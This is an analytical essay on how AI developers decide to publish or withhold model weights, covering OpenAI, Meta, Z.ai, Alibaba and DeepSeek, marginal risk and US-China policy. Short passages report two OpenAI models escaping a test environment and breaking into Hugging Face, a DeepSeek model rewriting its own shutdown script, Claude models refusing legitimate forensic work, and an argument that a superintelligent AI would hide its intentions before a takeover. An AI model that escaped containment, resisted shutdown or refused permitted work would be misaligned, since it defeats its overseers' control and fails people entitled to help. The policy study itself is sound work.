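In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It said it would discuss the strategy again in six months, and did not promise to withhold the weights forever. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, describes OpenAI as having "relented" after nine months.

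OpenAI had used the time before it released the full GPT-2 model to collect evidence, so pressure may not have been the only reason for the release. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the version from August. OpenAI's detection program recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already public.

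Some of these findings were bad, but OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, apparently because it had seen little harm from the smaller versions. Few people would now call the release a mistake. A binding promise to withhold the model would have kept a useful research tool private for little gain in safety.

OpenAI kept its next main language models closed. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. On 31 March, he announced that it would publish an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". He promised extra testing because people would be able to modify the model.

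Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss twice. In June he said it would come later in the summer because his researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after concluding that even a maliciously retrained copy stayed below its "High" threshold for danger.

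OpenAI therefore kept its promise and let testing affect the date. The case does not show whether OpenAI would have canceled the release if the results had been worse, because the test results, the company's interests and the government's wishes all favored publication. By July, OpenAI had spent more than three months telling programmers to expect the model, and later that month the US government published an AI plan that encouraged open-weight models.

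### Meta's changes of course

Meta was for years the best-known American supporter of open weights. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected its open Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting the following year. But he also said on a podcast, according to Dataconomy, that if a model's abilities changed so much that "it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't."

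Meta at first kept to its release plans. It announced its largest Llama 3 model in April 2024, while the model was still in training, and published the weights 96 days later as Llama 3.1 405B. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion weights that was also still in training, but it never published that model. Disappointing performance seems to have been the reason. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release.

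Zuckerberg became more cautious that summer, writing in a letter on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, with closed weights. The company offered other companies only a private preview at the time and said it hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026).

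Meta did give a safety reason. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing." According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company rated the model "high risk" before adding safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people make or use chemical or biological weapons. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to deter persistent misuse and monitor users over time. With these in place, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and put the model into its Meta AI assistant. Monitoring works only on a hosted service, so Wang's conclusion about open release was reasonable.

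However, the tests were weak evidence on that question. Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have the weights. It did compare Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the hardest steps toward an attack, and the best of those models was not far behind.

| Steps tested | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
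| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

If these scores are a fair guide, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added some chemical risk and probably little biological risk. A company eager to release the weights could have used the scores to argue for doing so. Meta presumably also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights of its first competitive model in a year.

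### Muse Spark 1.2 becomes public

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again gives a "high risk" rating before safeguards. Version 1.2, also closed, followed on 5 August. Five days later, Meta promised to publish an open-weight version of 1.2 in the coming weeks. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) notes that Meta had not mentioned open source at the launch, and argues that Meta was probably responding to something when it reversed itself within a working week.

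Meta published the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. The release is version 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta has not released the weights of the original April model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, counts only one earlier open model in the series, the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

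It is unclear what made version 1.2 suitable when its predecessor was not. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the open release, and that the model met its thresholds. But users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The thresholds may also have changed, since Meta now refers to its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and in April used an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". Meta put detailed results on the model's download page and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but the release would be permanent before outsiders could read that report.

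Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta had commercial and political motives for releasing open weights: to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have an argument for government support. Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones and asked Washington to remove obstacles to them. Patience adds that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gives up less revenue by publishing a model than a company that sells access would. However, Meta loses the data it would have collected from users of a hosted service.

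A simpler explanation, from the blog post *Open Weight Durability*, is that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Meta's recent decisions fit this explanation fairly well. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early September Meta had not decided whether to open the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. By the time Meta published version 1.2, it had launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons and said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

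Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. This could make Meta's decisions more predictable. Meta would still be supervising itself, but part of the decision would no longer belong to the executives who launch the models. In April, the chief AI officer was one of two key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk rating. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the directors. Patience thinks the real test will come when Meta considers publishing a truly frontier model.

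### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai kept to its plan for GLM-5.3. It gave vetted partners access first and published the weights on 28 August 2026, two weeks after announcing the delay.

Z.ai already had some worrying results when it announced the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into well-protected software, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai had given much the same reason for its delay.

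It is less clear what Z.ai learned during the two weeks. A Chinese news report on the release of *GLM-5.3* describes the evaluation as comprehensive but gives no findings. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last of these protections is part of the weights. The licence also requires a security review of any organization with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer the model as a service. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies, but not over criminals, who will ignore the requirement.

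A researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. But the delay may have been only a small disadvantage to Z.ai. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, so Z.ai's two-week delay is at the upper end of the normal range. A company that sets the publication date before testing starts puts pressure on its testers, because anyone who finds a serious problem has to argue for breaking a public promise.

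### Alibaba's flagships

Alibaba kept several of its best Qwen models closed in the first half of 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists three closed models from that period alongside two less capable ones with open weights. Alibaba changed direction on 3 August, when it launched Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and planned to publish the weights the following week (Quartz, 2026).

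Alibaba did publish the weights, but unlike the model on its own service, the downloadable version handles only text and can't take very long inputs, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and companies that earn more than $50 million a year from services built on it need a separate licence. A developer can evidently announce "open" weights and still withhold features and set conditions on commercial use.

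The motive was at least partly commercial. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* explains that open weights attract programmers, who then tend to run their work on Alibaba's paid cloud service.

In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba is not known to have publicly promised to open this model, so it did not necessarily break a plan, and it could still publish the weights. But anyone who expected Qwen3.8-Max to mark a lasting return to openness would have been wrong within four months. The launch also fits the prediction in *Open Weight Durability* that a Chinese company probably would not publish a model that beat the best American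 ones.

### Which way the plans changed

The cases fall into two groups, depending on whether the developer moved toward or away from publication. The motives in the table are judgements, because companies rarely admit to commercial reasons when they also have a safety reason.

| Case | Direction | Likely main motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Toward publication | Little evidence of misuse |
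| Behemoth, 2025 | Away | Disappointing performance |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Published as promised, but late | Further research, then safety tests |
| Llama to Muse Spark, April 2026 | Away | Safety and commercial interest |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Toward publication | Commercial interest |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Published as planned | Safety, at little cost |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August to October 2026 | Toward publication | Commercial and political interest |
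| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Away | Probably commercial interest |

Developers change their release plans easily, as the commitment argument predicts, but they moved away from publication as often as toward it, which the simple form of the argument does not predict. Pressure after training depends on how a company makes money. If a model turns out very well and the company can sell access to it, the company has a reason to keep the weights private. RedMonk adds that American companies fear distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

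When a developer withholds weights it had planned to publish, it can hurt customers who had planned to use them, but the authority can still decide either way. Only publishing weights that a developer had planned to withhold could do permanent harm, and a binding promise to withhold would have prevented all three such releases in the table. The GPT-2 release turned out to be harmless, and it is too early to judge the other two.

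The companies that gain most from publishing weights are usually behind their competitors, and their models tend to add less to what people can already download. An authority has more reason to worry about a company that depends on open release and finds its new model unexpectedly dangerous. Z.ai was close to that position in August, and it published after two weeks.

Governments have had limited influence on these decisions. The American orders that delayed or suspended models in June 2026 applied to closed ones, and no government is known to have asked any of these developers to cancel a planned release of weights. Governments have mostly encouraged open releases. RedMonk describes a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion that helps support open-model companies. Kitson connects Muse Spark Open with the European Union's exemption for open-source models, though the exemption gives developers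 little reason to publish a model near the frontier.

### Whether tests stopped any release

None of these cases clearly shows a test result alone stopping a planned open release. Muse Spark comes closest, because Meta found a danger and then said the model was unsuitable for open release. But Meta had not promised to release that model openly, and it had other reasons not to. Meta apparently held back Behemoth because of its quality, and Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 because it had skipped a safety test.

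Tests did affect what developers published and when. OpenAI took an extra three and a half weeks to finish testing gpt-oss, and Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro after seeing how well the model could hack. Developers seem much more willing to delay or alter a model than to cancel its release. Altering the model is a good outcome if it works, but if it doesn't, as Moonshot's modest results suggest can happen, the developer may feel it has done enough and publish anyway.

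Whether any developer has published weights despite a bad result depends on what counts as bad. OpenAI published GPT-2 after researchers had adapted it to write propaganda. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after warning that it was very good at exploiting software flaws. Neither company had announced in advance what result would stop a release, so neither broke its own rules.

Muse Spark 1.2 may be the most serious case. Meta rated both earlier versions "high risk" before safeguards. Unless the new version has less knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology, or Meta has a good argument that existing open models are just as capable, the company has published an ability it considered high risk a few months earlier. The promised evaluation report should clarify this.

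### A small and self-selected record

Developers announced seven of the releases mentioned here before they published any weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Behemoth, gpt-oss, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark 1.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They carried out six, and no dangerous test result stopped any of the seven. Even if these seven were a random sample, they would be weak evidence that tests rarely stop releases. If tests stopped 35% of all planned releases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case among seven.

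The public cases are not a random sample, because companies usually announce a release when they are fairly confident of going ahead. If a company tested a model early, found something alarming and quietly kept the weights, outsiders would not hear of it, so the public cases probably understate how often tests change release decisions. They may also understate how often developers release weights despite bad results, since companies choose which results to report.

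These cases are also hard to apply to the commitment argument, which is about plans made before training. OpenAI and Z.ai announced their plans for GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 when the models already existed, and Meta made its promise about Muse Spark 1.2 after launching it. Developers clearly raised the prospect of release before the model was finished only for gpt-oss and the two large Llama models. For the other models, the developers' intentions at the start of training are mostly unknown, so nobody can say how much their plans changed.

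Voluntary plans also cannot show how well developers would keep a binding promise. Meta could reverse its position in five days because no law, licence or contract prevented it. A company that risked losing its permission to train might have behaved quite differently. An authority could start collecting better evidence, without making release plans binding, by having each developer file one before training and publicly explain any later change.

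## What withholding achieves when similar weights are already public

When similar weights are already public, a developer that keeps its promise to withhold a model's weights protects people only from the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk those weights would have added.

### Why marginal risk depends on the date

Hacking ability shows how quickly the comparison with public weights can change. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward working attacks on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026, scored 24.4%. A developer that applied that month to train an open model expected to score 50% would have been proposing to release a model that scored about twice as high as any the public could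 already download.

In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. After that, releasing the planned model would have given hackers little that they didn't already have. If the authority had demanded in June that the developer promise never to release the weights, the promise would have lost most of its purpose before the developer finished training.

Marginal risk can also rise. Suppose existing open models let a criminal gang attempt 80 break-ins a month, and a new one would let it attempt 100. If defenses stop 95% of attempts, publishing the new model adds one successful break-in a month. If companies then cut their security budgets and defenses stop only half, publishing the same weights adds ten.

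An early decision can therefore turn out too strict or too lenient by the time the model is ready. A decision made after testing can also become outdated, but the authority can at least reconsider a refusal.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon a decision becomes outdated depends largely on how long open models take to match closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

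AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon repeat the jumps that closed models had made in April. A newer estimate suggests they had not done so by late summer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

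Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, it counted back from the day the weights became public to the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score.

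| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

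Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing of the gap between open models and the frontier, though people often say it is closing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December even though the model had not changed. These figures leave out the models that companies keep for internal use, so the true frontier is probably further ahead.

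### What the delay buys defenders

If a company withholds the weights of a frontier model, an open model of similar ability will probably appear a few months later. AISI describes those months as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses.

In Commey's illustrative example, defenders need about five months on average to get ready. If the same share of those remaining finishes each month, about 57% will be ready after four months and 77% after seven. If defenders need two years on average, as the owners of old industrial equipment might, only 15% will be ready after four months and 25% after seven. For these slower defenders, withholding by one company makes little difference unless other developers also withhold.

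Withholding the leading *open* model causes a shorter delay, because its closest open rivals are not far behind. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, Amazon might have published an equally capable model some months later, and another Chinese company might have done so sooner.

### What the delay costs everyone else

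Withholding weights delays many people who would never misuse them. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that organizations can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it, and rely on it because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait for a distant server or risk losing its connection.

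Open models are also cheap, which puts pressure on the prices of closed ones. On the hacking tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. A rule that delayed open models by six months would weaken the competition facing closed-model companies for that time.

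Withholding can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help analyze the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. The company then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

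This is good evidence for having capable open models but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, and it was useful because it did not refuse. Providers could give vetted security teams access to hosted models with fewer restrictions, though a company under attack needs that access immediately.

The benefits of a release also shrink once similar weights are public. In the worked example, publishing was the better choice only when the chance of danger was below 6%. If a comparable open model already exists, so that publishing gains 20 instead of 60 and risks 47 instead of 940, the threshold rises to about 30%. The loss might well fall further than the gain, because an attacker needs only one capable model, while users benefit from competition among several. If the two fell in proportion, the threshold would stay at 6% and the decision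 would matter less.

### Whether to wait for a first warning

The companies that signed the July open letter want restrictions to come after harms have been demonstrated. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI taking control from humans, accepts much of that position for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin, so campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first warning would be too late.

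Alexander thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this test, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. But he thinks open weights add only a limited amount to this danger, because closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models were safe, they could warn people and help them prepare.

Hacking does not meet the test. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but Alexander expects governments to respond long before the internet collapses. He applies similar reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, and AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a panic and a ban.

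Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument, that such attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt one in between. If the interval lasted one year, the chance of no warning would be 61% if AI-assisted attempts came once every two years on average, and 5% if they came three times a year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone would alarm people enough.

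An attack might also fail as a warning because nobody learns that AI was involved. A hosting company can search its records after an attack, but someone who runs a model at home leaves no such records. A ban would also come too late for the weights already in circulation. Alexander's argument requires those weights to be only modestly dangerous, and they might be at first, but they could become more dangerous later.

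His advice is also meant for campaigners with limited political influence, who would have to fight a strong coalition to get a ban. A licensing authority that already has the power to refuse a release would face much less political opposition if it acted early. It could reasonably tolerate some harm from hacking while it watches for warnings, because defenders can repair most flaws once they know about them. It has less reason to wait in biology, where the first serious attack could be far worse than a warning.

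### Small increases that add up

A weakness of marginal risk as a standard for release is that small increases add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss. If an authority approved any model at most 5% more dangerous than the best open one, the danger could double after about 15 releases, even though every decision followed the rule. Several companies releasing models in turn could reach that point quickly.

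The release policy that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 shows one way to limit this problem. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model can therefore face strict conditions because of one dangerous ability, even if it is unremarkable overall.

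| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against fixed "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

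DeepSeek tests every candidate without the filters that protect its hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives a recent reason to do so. In a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

A release that stays below the best open model does not raise the highest ability available to the public. Any release that matches or exceeds it triggers the red-line analysis, so small increases should not accumulate unnoticed. This works only if the red lines stay fixed. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the top tier, so outsiders could not easily tell if a line had moved. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee also includes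 product and operations staff, though the company says it keeps its safety evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases.

The lowest tier, L1, is a weaker point. If any company in the world publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can treat every slightly weaker model as L1. This adds risk mainly when the weaker model is also cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so a model like it would now count as L1 for hacking, but a criminal could make nearly 40 times as many attempts with it for the same money.

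A licensing authority could avoid much of this by comparing each model with the open models available on a fixed date as well as with today's best. The first comparison would show how far the total had risen, and the second whether withholding the model could still prevent anything.

### If China does not join

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that wide use abroad helps them improve their models.

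A withholding rule that covered only the United States and its allies would have blocked Ergo on 1 December but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model that had already been public for 27 days. Such a rule would prevent more harm if an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese one. So far, American companies have mostly kept those models closed voluntarily.

Developers might also move their training to a country that does not demand the promise, and users could switch to foreign models. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese open models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers gained markets elsewhere. The comparison fairly describes how customers outside the ban would behave, but it is imperfect because an imported car, unlike an open model, cannot help someone attack a hospital's computers.

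Hedlin argues that the United States needs frontier open models before it can negotiate. If China alone had them, an American proposal to restrict them would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. If both countries had them, both would be making comparable sacrifices. Hedlin proposes that Washington promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The bargaining argument is plausible, but the subsidy would also bring open models closer to the frontier and give defenders less time to prepare. Ergo and Muse Spark Open may already give the United States enough to bargain with.

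### What Chinese policy says about open models

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both "openness" and "security and controllability" in AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change that judgment, but doubts that fear of political dissent will, because China already monitors its internet closely.

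Even before the speech, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

The draft export rules that followed on 16 October, which cover 23 AI technologies, were milder toward open models. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, explains that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. But companies that publish AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as they file, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public.

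It is unclear how these provisions apply together to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. If its weights count as restricted technology, the automatic licence could still allow their release. If they count as banned technology, China would have a stricter rule on publication than the United States.

China's government has at least added a step before publication. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television.

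Chinese developers are also withholding some abilities. MiniMax found that its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

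These Chinese measures apply when a model is ready for release. An international rule requiring tests before publication could build on them, though Beijing would have to start refusing some licences instead of granting them automatically. A rule requiring promises before training would be a much larger change for China, whose developers rely on open release to win users abroad. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss such a rule, and a channel for reporting incidents.
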